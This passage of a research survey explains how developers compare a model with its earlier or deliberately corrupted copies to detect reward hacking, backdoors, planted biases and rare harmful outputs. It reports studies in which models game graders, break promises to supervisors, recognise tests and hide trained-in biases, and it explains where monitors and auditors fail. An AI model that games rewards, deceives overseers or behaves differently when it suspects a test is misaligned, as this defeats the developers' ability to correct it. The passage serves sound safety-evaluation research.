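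To find exploits more efficiently, EleutherAI fine-tuned another copy of GPT-OSS-20b, the donor, on the kinds of exploit used in the test. The donor's training examples had no reasoning between the question and the exploit. The researchers then let the donor reason before answering, and it still produced exploits about 34% of the time. Because the training had not directly changed how the donor reasons, its reasoning should still look natural to the subject model, yet lead towards cheating. The researchers put the first few words of that reasoning at the start of the subject's reasoning and let the subject continue. They call this reasoning interpolation.

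The borrowed openings make exploits more common than they would otherwise be. A standard correction called importance sampling allows for this:

p̂ = (1/|T|) Σₜ (1/mₜ) Σᵢ Eₜ(xᵢ) · pₙ(yᵢ|t) / qₙ(yᵢ|t)

T is a set of problems, and mₜ is the number of attempts at problem t. On each attempt, yᵢ is the n-word opening borrowed from the donor, and xᵢ is the subject's continuation. Eₜ is 1 if the attempt is an exploit and 0 otherwise. The subject assigns the opening probability pₙ, and the donor assigns it qₙ. If we treat the donor as the corrupted twin and the subject as the clean one, pₙ/qₙ equals exp(−D) for the opening.

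Suppose the donor starts with "We could bypass the check" 20% of the time and the subject does so 0.01% of the time. The ratio of the subject's probability to the donor's is 0.0005. If the subject goes on to cheat in 40% of its continuations, this opening adds 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.0005 = 0.00004 to the estimate. That equals the chance that the subject would write the opening unaided (0.01%) and then cheat (40%).

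The method works best with openings that the subject might plausibly write and that often lead to exploits. EleutherAI compared three sources of openings at the first checkpoint:

| Source of the opening | Log-probability of 5 words under the subject | Exploits after 5 words | Exploits after 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor made from the same model | −15.8 | 4.1% | 18.6% |
| Donor made from Qwen 3 8B | −44.5 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
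| Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked to write reasoning that leads to the exploit | −28.8 | 0.5% | 0.9% |

A difference of 13 in log-probability means that the related donor's typical opening was about 440,000 times as probable as Claude's. Even so, the estimated exploit rates were far too low early in training:

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
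| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻² |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

The first three estimates are too low by two to five orders of magnitude. Between checkpoints 6 and 15 the estimate fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose. Each early estimate depended on between one and ten successful exploits with very uneven weights. (The later estimates above 1 are impossible as probabilities and come from the same unstable weighting.)

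Importance sampling is correct on average if the donor could produce every opening that the subject could, but in practice the donor seldom produced the openings that led to most early exploits. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the subject's own exploits followed reasoning that contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". By checkpoint 44, this share had fallen to 16.7%. Early exploits mostly looked like accidents, whereas the donor's reasoning was about cheating on purpose. A low estimate therefore can't show that a training run is safe.

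The trend in the estimates was more useful. EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first two or three checkpoints and used its slope to predict which kinds of exploit would eventually appear in more than 10% of attempts. The AUROC was 1.00 with the related donor, 0.82 with the Qwen donor and 0.52 with Claude's openings. Using the log-probability of ready-made exploits, with no reasoning before them, gave an AUROC of 0.45.

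The perfect score is based on only 16 cases, each a kind of exploit in a particular training run. The exploit became common in six cases. Of the other ten, eight came from control training on other data and only two from the model trained on exploits. A method that could tell exploit training from control training, and otherwise guessed, would have an expected AUROC of 0.90. EleutherAI also warns that the control data differed from the exploit problems in style, format and content, while the exploits used in training and testing were alike in style and format. The ranking of the methods is still informative because they were all evaluated on the same easy test.

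### Reading a cheating copy's activations

The choice of control data is also a problem for a monitor that reads a model's activations as the model generates text. To build the monitor described in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained two LoRA adapters for the same model. They trained the hack adapter on School of Reward Hacks, a public dataset of answers that exploit flaws in how they are scored, and the control adapter on Stanford Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers.

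Both adapters then answered the same prompts. At several layers, a sparse autoencoder converted each token's activations into features, and a simple classifier learned to predict from these features which adapter was running. The monitor averages the classifiers' probabilities over the layers and over all the tokens of the answer, or of the reasoning if there is any. It flags a hack if the average is at least 0.5.

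Wilhelm and colleagues tested the monitor on adapters left out of its training. These adapters had been trained on data containing 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. The monitor's average score rose with the share of hacking examples in all three model families, although it levelled off in Qwen. Its F1 scores on these adapters ranged from 0.76 to 0.95, measured against GPT-4o's judgments of the answers. The signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's, so how soon the monitor could interrupt an answer would depend on the model.

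However, the classifiers were trained to recognise which adapter was running, not which answers were hacks, because everything the hack adapter wrote was labelled as hacking. The training datasets, School of Reward Hacks and Alpaca, also differ in more than honesty. The F1 scores don't show what the monitor detects. If GPT-4o judged 82% of an adapter's answers to be hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.90. For Qwen, the score was lowest (0.784) on the pure hack adapter, even though the monitor had trained on it. This could happen if the monitor recognised the adapter but GPT-4o considered many of the adapter's answers honest. A control adapter trained on honest answers to the School of Reward Hacks tasks would make a better test.

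### Recovering the reward from two models

IR³, the method by Beigi and colleagues that recovers a reward from two models, starts from a suspect model and its earlier version. The suspect has been through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores its answers. IR³ needs only sample answers from before and after this training. For each prompt, it puts one answer from the trained model, y⁺, among several from the earlier one (normally four), and trains a new network R to pick it out. The network minimises

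−log [exp R(x, y⁺) / (exp R(x, y⁺) + Σⱼ exp R(x, yⱼ⁻))]

If R gives the trained model's answer a score of 2 and the other four a score of 0, the fraction is 0.65 and the loss is 0.43. The loss is lowest when R equals D plus a constant for each prompt, so R recovers the reward without either model's probabilities.

Beigi and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. The rewards they recovered had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true ones. They also trained new models on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 preferred these to the original models in 48% of head-to-head comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference.

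The recovered reward includes everything that RLHF encouraged, both good and bad. To separate the two, IR³ uses a sparse autoencoder to split each score into contributions from individual features. It then compares each feature's contribution on known hacks with its usual contribution:

H = (average on hacks − usual average) / usual standard deviation

A feature counts as a hacking feature if it raises the reward on hacks and H is above 2. For models that had learned to write overlong answers, 22 features met both conditions, including ones for restating points and adding needless caveats. The table gives the AUROC for using the contribution of hacking features to detect hacked answers.

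| Kind of hacking | Original reward model's score | Simple rule for this kind | Hacking features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimising a flawed reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Overlong answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive refusals | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Retraining the model with a penalty on these features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%.

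IR³ needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of each kind of hacking. Comparing the two models shows what training changed, and the tester uses the examples to determine which of those changes count as hacking. The method can't identify a kind of hacking without examples of it.

### Training a hacker against an auditor

A cheating model can supply such examples itself. Several of the same researchers take this approach in a separate paper, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They train a corrupted twin, the Hacker, together with a small detector network, the Auditor. The Hacker starts as a copy of the model from before RLHF and learns to maximise the average of

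R(x, y) + λ log A(h) − β KL(Hacker‖original)

R is now a fixed reward model, and h is its internal representation of the answer. A(h) is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuinely good. The Hacker is rewarded for scoring well and for fooling the Auditor, and the last term keeps the Hacker's language close to the original model's.

The Auditor learns from answers that people preferred and from the Hacker's exploits. Since the Hacker sometimes writes good answers too, the researchers keep only those of its answers for which

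S = (1 − C) · G

is high. G is the Hacker's lead over the preferred answer in reward, divided by the preferred answer's lead over a rejected one. If the three rewards are 5, 3 and 1, G is 1. C measures whether the move from the rejected answer to the Hacker's points the same way, inside the reward model, as the move from the rejected answer to the preferred one. If C is 0.2, S is 0.8, which marks an answer that earned a high reward without resembling what people liked.

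The researchers then freeze the Auditor and use it in an ordinary round of RLHF, where the reward becomes R · A(h)^γ. In a test on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits with similarly high rewards, the Auditor gave the genuine answers an average probability of 0.89 and the exploits 0.21. With γ = 2, an answer at 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one at 0.21 keeps 4%. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

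| Training | Sycophancy rate | Answer length in tokens | Coding tasks gamed | Coding tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| RLHF, reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| RLHF with the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers gave much of the benefit, and the Auditor added more. But the Auditor's genuine examples came from a preference dataset and its exploits from the Hacker, so it could have learned to recognise the Hacker's writing. Beigi and colleagues tested for a different shortcut, reliance on the direction that C measures. When they chose test answers for which that direction was misleading, the Auditor's AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, while that of a detector using the direction alone fell from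 0.64 to 0.43. The RLHF results are better evidence that the Auditor did not simply recognise the Hacker's writing, because one model wrote all the answers in that round, and it gamed fewer coding tasks while solving more of them.

An Auditor trained on one kind of hacking sometimes detected another. The AUROC was 0.75 to 0.77 for transfer between sycophancy and overlong answers, but only 0.55 to 0.62 between either of these and coding. The Hacker's hacking generalised more widely than the Auditor's detection. Training the Hacker only to game coding tasks raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%. The method requires access to the reward model's internals, so outside testers usually couldn't use it.

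### Twins with opposite beliefs

A copy trained on exploits differs from a clean one in many ways besides its willingness to cheat. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI avoid much of this problem by making two copies that differ in what they believe about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work. They wanted to measure reward-seeking, which is how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

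Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model might skip difficult tests out of habit, without any notion of a grader, and a reward-seeking model behaves well as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Watching the second model work would not reveal its reward-seeking, so the researchers change its beliefs and see whether its behaviour shifts to match.

They do this by fine-tuning the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, that treat a falsehood as fact. For example, the documents might report that OpenAI's graders prefer list comprehensions to for-loops, two ways of building a list in the programming language Python. The documents never show a model acting on the preference, because the copy might then imitate it.

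Planting only the belief that the grader likes comprehensions isn't enough to show why a model starts writing them. The model may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like comprehensions too. Early experiments ran into this problem. The researchers had trained models to please one known party, but the behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law favoured comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership would support EU law, and used them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' blog post, also raises the possibility that the documents just make comprehensions more salient.

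Each copy therefore learns about two parties who disagree. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. If R is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

Højmark and colleagues usually calculate the gap in log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)), because a percentage close to 0 or 100 has little room to move. A simple model shows why the comparison is cleaner. Let b be the original model's log-odds of writing a comprehension. Suppose the grader's preference shifts them by g, the users' preference by u, and every side effect that the two sets of documents share by s. Then

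first copy: b + s + g − u

second copy: b + s − g + u

difference: 2(g − u)

The starting habit cancels out, as do shared side effects such as any general increase in comprehensions from reading about them, so the gap reflects the grader's influence relative to the users'. A gap of zero could mean that the model ignores both parties or gives them equal weight. The gap would also be misleading if the documents about the grader were more convincing than those about users. To limit this, the researchers matched the two sets in number of documents, total length, tone and structure.

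Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the party the model was trained to please. On three other task sets, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

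A more independent check used two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained to reward hack by altering test files. The average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, another model with public weights, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood had already noticed that the training had a weaker effect on Kimi. None of the invented documents mentioned altering test files, so the larger gaps suggest that the training had taught the models more than that specific behaviour.

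The researchers then examined four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap grew during training whenever the grader was one of the two parties. It changed much less when the documents described conflicts between users, leadership and EU law, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

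They also used the method to study honesty. In their test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but can't finish its task without it. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise. The log-odds in the last column are calculated from the percentages.

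| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing. Most of the gap between the two copies therefore came from the one that learned the opposite. This is consistent with the model already assuming that graders reward finished tasks. But the documents also draw attention to honesty and promises, and both sets made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often.

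The o3 results come from one training run, and Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably. On a new model, a small gap could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. A more capable model might also realise that someone had planted the beliefs and hide how it would otherwise behave.

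## What do a model's outputs before and after fine-tuning reveal?

The methods for catching reward hacking start from a particular suspicion. A developer who has just finished a stage of training may have only a general worry that something unintended changed, and copies of the model from before and after. Ordinary testing will probably miss a new behaviour that appears once in 10,000 answers. But a model's logits carry more information than the words it writes, and they can shift noticeably while the behaviour is still rare.

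### Making rare behaviour common

Goodfire introduced a simple way to use that information, now known as logit-difference amplification. It exaggerates whatever the training changed. At each step, the program runs both models on the same text and draws the next token from

softmax(z_after + α(z_after − z_before))

Setting α = 0 gives the trained model, and α = −1 gives the earlier one. A positive α goes past the trained model in the direction training moved it. If the trained model is the suspect and the earlier one is the reference, the rule multiplies each token's probability by exp(αD), whereas DExperts multiplies it by exp(−αD). *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) reverses Goodfire's formula to steer a model away from toxic proteins.

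Suppose training raised the probability of an alarming word from 0.001% to 0.01% and left the other words almost unchanged. Each unit of α then multiplies the word's odds by ten:

| α | Probability of the word |
|---|---|
| −1 (before training) | 0.001% |
| 0 (after training) | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 4 | 50% |

Goodfire fine-tuned copies of a small Llama model on medical advice, with a different share of bad advice for each copy. It then gave each copy a prompt in which a user said she had had enough of her husband and asked what to do. For the copy trained on 5% bad advice, amplification at α = 0.3 raised the rate of harmful answers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30. A tester would need about 30,000 ordinary answers, or about 90 amplified ones, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. Across the copies, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more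 common, and it helped most when bad advice was scarce in the training data.

Where training raised a word's odds tenfold, an α of 0.3 raises them only twofold. But the effect compounds over an answer, so eight such words could make the answer roughly 250 times as probable. The judge, another language model, also marked a broad range of answers as harmful, from advice to get a gun to advice to build a friendship with the husband before leaving.

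Amplification can also give an early warning during training. Before a round of reinforcement learning, the small model OLMo 2 1B refused a particular hurtful request in all 50,000 tries, and afterwards it complied about once in 100. When 5% of the round was complete, it still refused every time, but the amplified version complied once in 25. The amplification required an α of 20 because so little training had barely changed the logits. Goodfire doesn't report how often the same α would make the model comply after harmless training, so the warning's false-alarm rate is unknown.

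A third test used the model with the hateful-phrase backdoor. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 answers, and setting α = 1 raised the rate to 1 in 50. A tester could therefore discover what the backdoor does without knowing the trigger. This works only because the backdoor occasionally produces the phrase without its trigger, which Goodfire notes a perfect backdoor would never do.

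### What Anthropic found in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), published with the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5, describes applying the method to that model. Anthropic compared it with an earlier snapshot from its training and with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. All three models were run on invented scenarios that encourage misbehavior, such as falsifying sales records to avoid being replaced.

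Sonnet 4.5 was more likely than either earlier model to write that such a scenario looked like a test. Amplification made these comments even more likely, and they often appeared earlier. In one scenario, Sonnet 4 started the task, Sonnet 4.5 analysed the situation without mentioning a test, and the amplified model wrote that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it. Anthropic takes this as a hint that Sonnet 4.5 may internally represent a scenario as a possible test even when it is unlikely to say so.

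That inference is plausible but uncertain, because the amplified model is a different model, and its remark shows only that training moved the logits towards such remarks in that context. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in more than 80% of its ordinary responses to a set of 100 such scenarios, so amplification intensified something Anthropic had already noticed. The result still matters when interpreting the safety scores, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use.

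On other prompts, amplification mainly made the model blunter. When a user made a factual error, the amplified model sometimes began by offering "a reality check". Anthropic attributes this to training against flattery and suggests that more of the same training might make the model rude. Such a forecast of where a trend would lead is useful to a developer even when the current model has no fault.

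### Why strong amplification ruins the text

The formula amplifies every difference between the models, whether or not it relates to harm. Suppose training also raised the probability of the end-of-text marker from 0.001% to 0.01% at each position inside an answer. At α = 1, about 98% of answers would get past 20 tokens. At α = 3, the marker would have a 9% chance at each position, and only about 15% of answers would get that far.

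Features of style and format can grow in the same way. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) lists the tokens that various kinds of fine-tuning boosted most often. For a model trained to love mathematics, the end-of-text marker was among the 100 most boosted tokens at 69% of positions. For a model trained to play a word-guessing game, the list includes many dashes joined to the next word. Strong amplification would fill the text with such tokens, and each odd token would also give both models an unfamiliar context for predicting the next one.

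The right α depends on how far training moved the logits, and there may be no value that works. Kocher and colleagues point out that the text may become incoherent before α is large enough to produce a token that is still very improbable.

In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off on models that had learned false facts from invented documents. They amplified the difference from the original model, had a language model summarise the resulting text, and scored the summary from 1 to 5 for how many exact details, such as names and numbers, it recovered. Some runs used contrastive decoding's plausibility cut-off, set at various fractions of the top token's probability.

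| α | Gemma 1B, no cut-off | Gemma 1B, cut-off 0.1 | Qwen 32B, no cut-off | Qwen 32B, cut-off 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.84 | 3.71 | 3.13 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 4.13 | 4.18 | 3.64 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 3.02 | 4.44 | 4.36 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 2.78 | 4.49 | 3.27 | 1.24 |

Without a cut-off, recovery improved at first and then declined. A mild cut-off prevented the decline in the smaller model, but a strict one removed the tokens that fine-tuning had taught the larger model. This is a serious drawback for safety testing. In the worked example, a cut-off of 0.1 would remove the alarming word at every α, because the trained model gives it a probability of only 0.01%.

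Facts that a model has learned thoroughly are easier to recover than rare misbehaviour. Brzozowski and colleagues left out the chat formatting and started the text with nothing or with a single word such as "The", so that the training would determine the topic. At such points the model's next-token predictions are very uncertain, and *Logit Grafting* found that the effects of post-training are concentrated there, changing only 4–13% of generated tokens. With one standard setting, Brzozowski and colleagues' average score was at least 4 in 16 of 20 combinations of model and topic. A score of 4 requires recovering at least two exact details. A method based on activations averaged 2.42.

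The amplified text also mentioned a fictional expert called Dr Elena Rodriguez, whatever the subject. The language model that wrote the training documents kept reusing her name. Only 0.5% of the documents about baking mentioned her, but 49% of the amplified passages from the baking models did. How often something appears in amplified text is therefore a poor guide to how often it appears in the training data.

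### From an amplified failure to its true rate

It is also a poor guide to how often the ordinary model will do something. Goodfire warns that its method overestimates prevalence, and a simple correction factor wouldn't fix this. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026), whose method also steers a model by altering its logits, reports similar gaps between steered and ordinary scores for political bias (48 points) and for encouraging self-harm (44 points) in the same model. But the ordinary model had to be sampled 63 times to match one steered answer for political bias, and 898 times for self-harm.

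One remedy is importance sampling, the reweighting method that EleutherAI used for reward hacks. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) samples from deliberately unsafe versions of a model and corrects for their difference from the original model. Its estimates match direct measurements with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) extrapolate instead. They mix the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy modified to remove its ability to refuse. As the original model's share of the mixture grows, the logarithm of the mixture's rate of compliance with a harmful request falls roughly linearly. They fit a line where compliance is common enough to count, then extend it to the original model. They tested this on requests that the original model had refused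 100 times out of 100, predicting which ones it would accept at least once in 100,000 tries. The predictions were as accurate as direct sampling with up to 30 times as many answers.

A reader of their post raised a good objection. Suppose the unsafe copy insults users by calling them numbskulls, while the original model calls users numbskulls once in a million answers and buffoons once in 100,000. Mixing in the unsafe copy makes "numbskull" more common but doesn't change how often "buffoon" appears. The line would then give an estimate of one in a million, about a tenth of the true rate of insults.

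Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) describe a method in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that needs only one batch of labelled answers. Their main example is a function that checks a secret token. A plain equality test can leak information about the secret through its running time, so they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to use a safer comparison. Two thousand answers from each model, before and after fine-tuning, usually contain no failures. They needed a few hundred thousand answers to measure both failure rates directly and learn whether the fine-tuning had helped.

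Their first step is to amplify the failure. Because safety training makes failures rarer, they start from the earlier model and move away from the fine-tuned one:

log p_α = log p_before + α(log p_before − log p_after) + constant

In ALE's convention, α = 0 is the model before fine-tuning, α = −1 is the fine-tuned model, and a positive α moves past the original model in the opposite direction from fine-tuning. An ALE value of α corresponds to −(1 + α) in Goodfire's formula, so an ALE value of 4.5 becomes −5.5. ALE amplifies what training removed, rather than what it added, as Goodfire's method does.

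The second step is to locate the best α for measurement. If α is too small, there are too few failures to count. If it is too large, the failure rate levels off near 100% and no longer shows how steeply it was rising. ALE looks for the range in between without labelling any answers. At each α it samples some answers, usually 128, and calculates the divergence of the amplified model from the earlier one. Let P be the failure rate at that α and q the rate at α = 0. Then

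KL = B(P, q) + P · K_fail + (1 − P) · K_ok

where B(P, q) = P log(P/q) + (1 − P) log((1 − P)/(1 − q))

B depends only on how often the model fails. The two K terms measure how the answers changed within the failing group and within the acceptable group, so they are the average counterpart of the nuisance term in D. ALE ignores them at this step. When every answer fails, B equals −log q, so the level at which the divergence stops growing suggests a value for q. For example, a plateau at 9.2 suggests a rate of about 1 in 10,000. ALE uses this value of q to convert each divergence into a rough failure rate. It then picks the highest α at which the logarithm of that rate still rises linearly. In the secret-token example, this α is 4.5.

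The third step is to estimate the true rate. ALE draws 1,024 fresh answers at the chosen α, called α*, and a program labels them. In the example 124 failed, a rate P* of 12.1%. Next, ALE needs the slope of the line. Write δ for log p_before − log p_after. For each failing answer, it calculates

G = Σₜ [δ(chosen token) − average δ over the amplified model's possible tokens]

This is how fast the answer's log-probability changes with α. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so the slope s of its logarithm is the average of G over failures. The estimate for any other value α is

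P(α) = P* · exp(s(α − α*))

If s were 1.5 (an invented value), the estimated failure rate would be about 1 in 7,000 before the fine-tuning and 1 in 32,000 after it.

ALE assumes that the slope stays constant from α* to the target. Under the formula, the log-odds between any two tokens change linearly with α, but the failure rate of whole answers may not. The method also requires full next-token probabilities from both models, a shared vocabulary, a definite test for failure, and fine-tuning that affects that failure.

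### How close the estimates came

Reichherzer and colleagues checked ALE against direct counts for 41 failure rates, 29 for single expressions and 12 for whole functions. For 37 of the 41, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000. Direct sampling with the same number of labelled answers would often have found no failures. In a set of 49 rates for single expressions, 30 had no failures in 1,024 direct samples.

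They also calculated an importance-sampling estimate from the same batch. The table gives five of the results for whole functions, with each estimate divided by the direct count. The last column shows how many real failures used a program that also appeared among the amplified failures.

| Task and checkpoint | Direct rate | ALE | Importance sampling | Real failures also found under amplification |
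|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, step 10 | 0.012% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| File loading, step 8 | 0.010% | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| File loading, step 9 | 0.008% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| Encryption, step 7 | 0.39% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| Pattern search, step 10 | 0.019% | 1.88 | 1.08 | 97% |

The first three rows show the buffoon problem. Importance sampling can only reweight failures that the amplified model writes, and when those differed from the real ones, its estimates were up to 77 times too low. ALE was usually closer, but some of that must be luck. The real failures in the two file-loading rows all loaded the file the safe way but mishandled an error, which the benchmark counts as a failure although it doesn't demonstrate a security hole. None of the step-8 programs appeared among the amplified failures, yet the estimate came within 14% of the direct count, which rested on only five failures.

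ALE is also sensitive to its second step. On single expressions, raising α one unit above the chosen value left only 6 of 35 estimates within a factor of three. ALE therefore gives no estimate when more than half of the labelled batch fails. The researchers added this rule after a case in which ALE would have overestimated two rates by factors of about 11 and 71. All the results come from one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. They exclude rare failures with fewer than five direct examples, where an estimate would be most valuable and hardest to check.

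### Reading a fingerprint from web text

ALE requires someone to say what counts as a failure. Diff Mining, the method of Kocher and colleagues, can suggest where to look. It never samples from amplified logits, so the text can't fall apart. Both models read the same ordinary web pages, and at each position c the program finds the tokens that training boosted most:

S(c) = the K tokens with the largest z_after − z_before

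count(v) = the number of positions c for which S(c) contains token v

The K tokens with the highest counts form the fingerprint. The suggested settings are 1,000 texts, the first 30 tokens of each and K = 100, so a token's count can be at most 30,000. A token can have a high count even if it is far too improbable for the model to write. Counting worked better than averaging the logit differences, which gave noisy or empty results.

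One test model had learned false facts about baking cakes, such as that the butter should be frozen and the oven at 450 degrees. On web text unrelated to baking, its logit for "cake" was higher than the original model's at 29,862 of 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average. The fingerprint included "Technique", "professionalism", "Precision" and "Frozen". An auditor could guess from these words that the documents concerned professional cookery, and perhaps that something was frozen. The words don't show which false claims the documents made, but amplified text can supply those details.

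Fine-tuning on one narrow subject leaves unusually obvious traces, so the researchers also diluted the training data with up to twice as much ordinary text as text about cakes. At every level of dilution, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the activation-based method. A GPT-5 agent that could question both models also described the training more accurately with Diff Mining's list of tokens. This comparison covered only the cake-baking versions of one small model.

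A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted biases, which further training had taught it to hide. For example, it had learned that automated graders prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The fingerprint contained tokens related to at least a third of the biases, including "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of several chemical elements. "AI" came first, which fits the biases' shared theme of AI graders.

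Kocher and colleagues had the full list of biases when they matched these tokens to them. An auditor without the list who saw "Kotlin" would still have to find out that the model avoids one particular feature of the language. "Tech" and "math" also count as matches, although an auditor could infer little from them alone. The choice of text also affects which tokens appear. Multilingual text brought out words for colours, which correspond to a bias about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems brought out "odds" and "probability".

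When a model has learned several things at once, non-negative matrix factorisation can group the tokens that training tends to boost in the same places. Kocher and colleagues used it to extract five groups from a model trained on false claims about cakes and about comments in computer code. One group was about baking and another mostly about coding. The other three reflected format rather than subject. One consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, an artefact of the headings in the training documents, another of lower-case word endings, and the last of miscellaneous capitalised words.

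Some artefacts could mislead an auditor more seriously. Adding ordinary web text to the training data often boosted pornographic and vulgar tokens. The researchers suggest that the web text contains such language or partly undid earlier training that had suppressed it. An auditor might conclude that someone had trained the model on pornography rather than ordinary web text. To filter out such tokens, the auditor would need some independent idea of what harmless training would have changed.

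### Which question each method answers

| Method | What an auditor learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Diff Mining | Which subjects and styles training made more prominent | What the model does with them, and whether it is harmful |
| Logit-difference amplification | What some of the changed behaviour looks like | How often it occurs without amplification |
| ALE | Roughly how often a specified failure occurs | Failures that nobody has specified |

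An auditor could use the methods in that order. If a fingerprint contains "Kotlin", the auditor could write prompts about Kotlin. Amplified answers to those prompts may reveal a fault, and a test for that fault would define what ALE counts. Kocher and colleagues recommend Diff Mining as a first pass.

The last step needs some adaptation because ALE's published estimates are for failures that fine-tuning had made rarer, while an auditor will often be looking for a failure that fine-tuning introduced. Reichherzer and colleagues did reverse the sign of the difference to amplify three checkpoints trained towards a failure. When they plotted failure rates against divergence from the original model instead of against α, the rates rose along much the same curve as for three checkpoints trained against a failure. This suggests that the method could work in both directions, although they report no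 accuracy figures for newly introduced failures.

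## What do the twins' internals reveal?

Diff Mining and logit-difference amplification rely on changes that reach a model's next-token predictions. A tester who has both models' weights can also compare their activations or the weights themselves. Either comparison might expose a change that the tester's own prompts would not bring out.

### Reading the subject of fine-tuning from unrelated text

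The simplest comparison of activations needs only subtraction and averaging. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) fed 10,000 samples of general web text to a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions j, they calculated

δⱼ = average of (activation after − activation before)

at the model's middle layer. The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. Whatever is peculiar to one text tends to average out, so δ keeps what the fine-tuning adds to every text.

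The result is a long list of numbers, which Minder and colleagues turn into words in two main ways. In the first, called Patchscope, they give the model a prompt that repeats each word after an arrow. They insert a multiple of δ at the last position and note which tokens the model predicts. Because the model continues the pattern of repetition, it tends to name whatever δ represents. In the second, called steering, they add a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations at every token while it answers unrelated questions.

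For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks" and "investments". When a user asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling the risk to earn higher returns. A more surprising case is a model that developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning. For that model, the tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

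To measure how useful this is, the researchers gave the results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 model organisms had learned. The agent could also ask both models a limited number of questions. A comparison agent had only ordinary answers and questions to work with. Another language model, which was given the correct answers, graded both agents' conclusions from 1 to 5.

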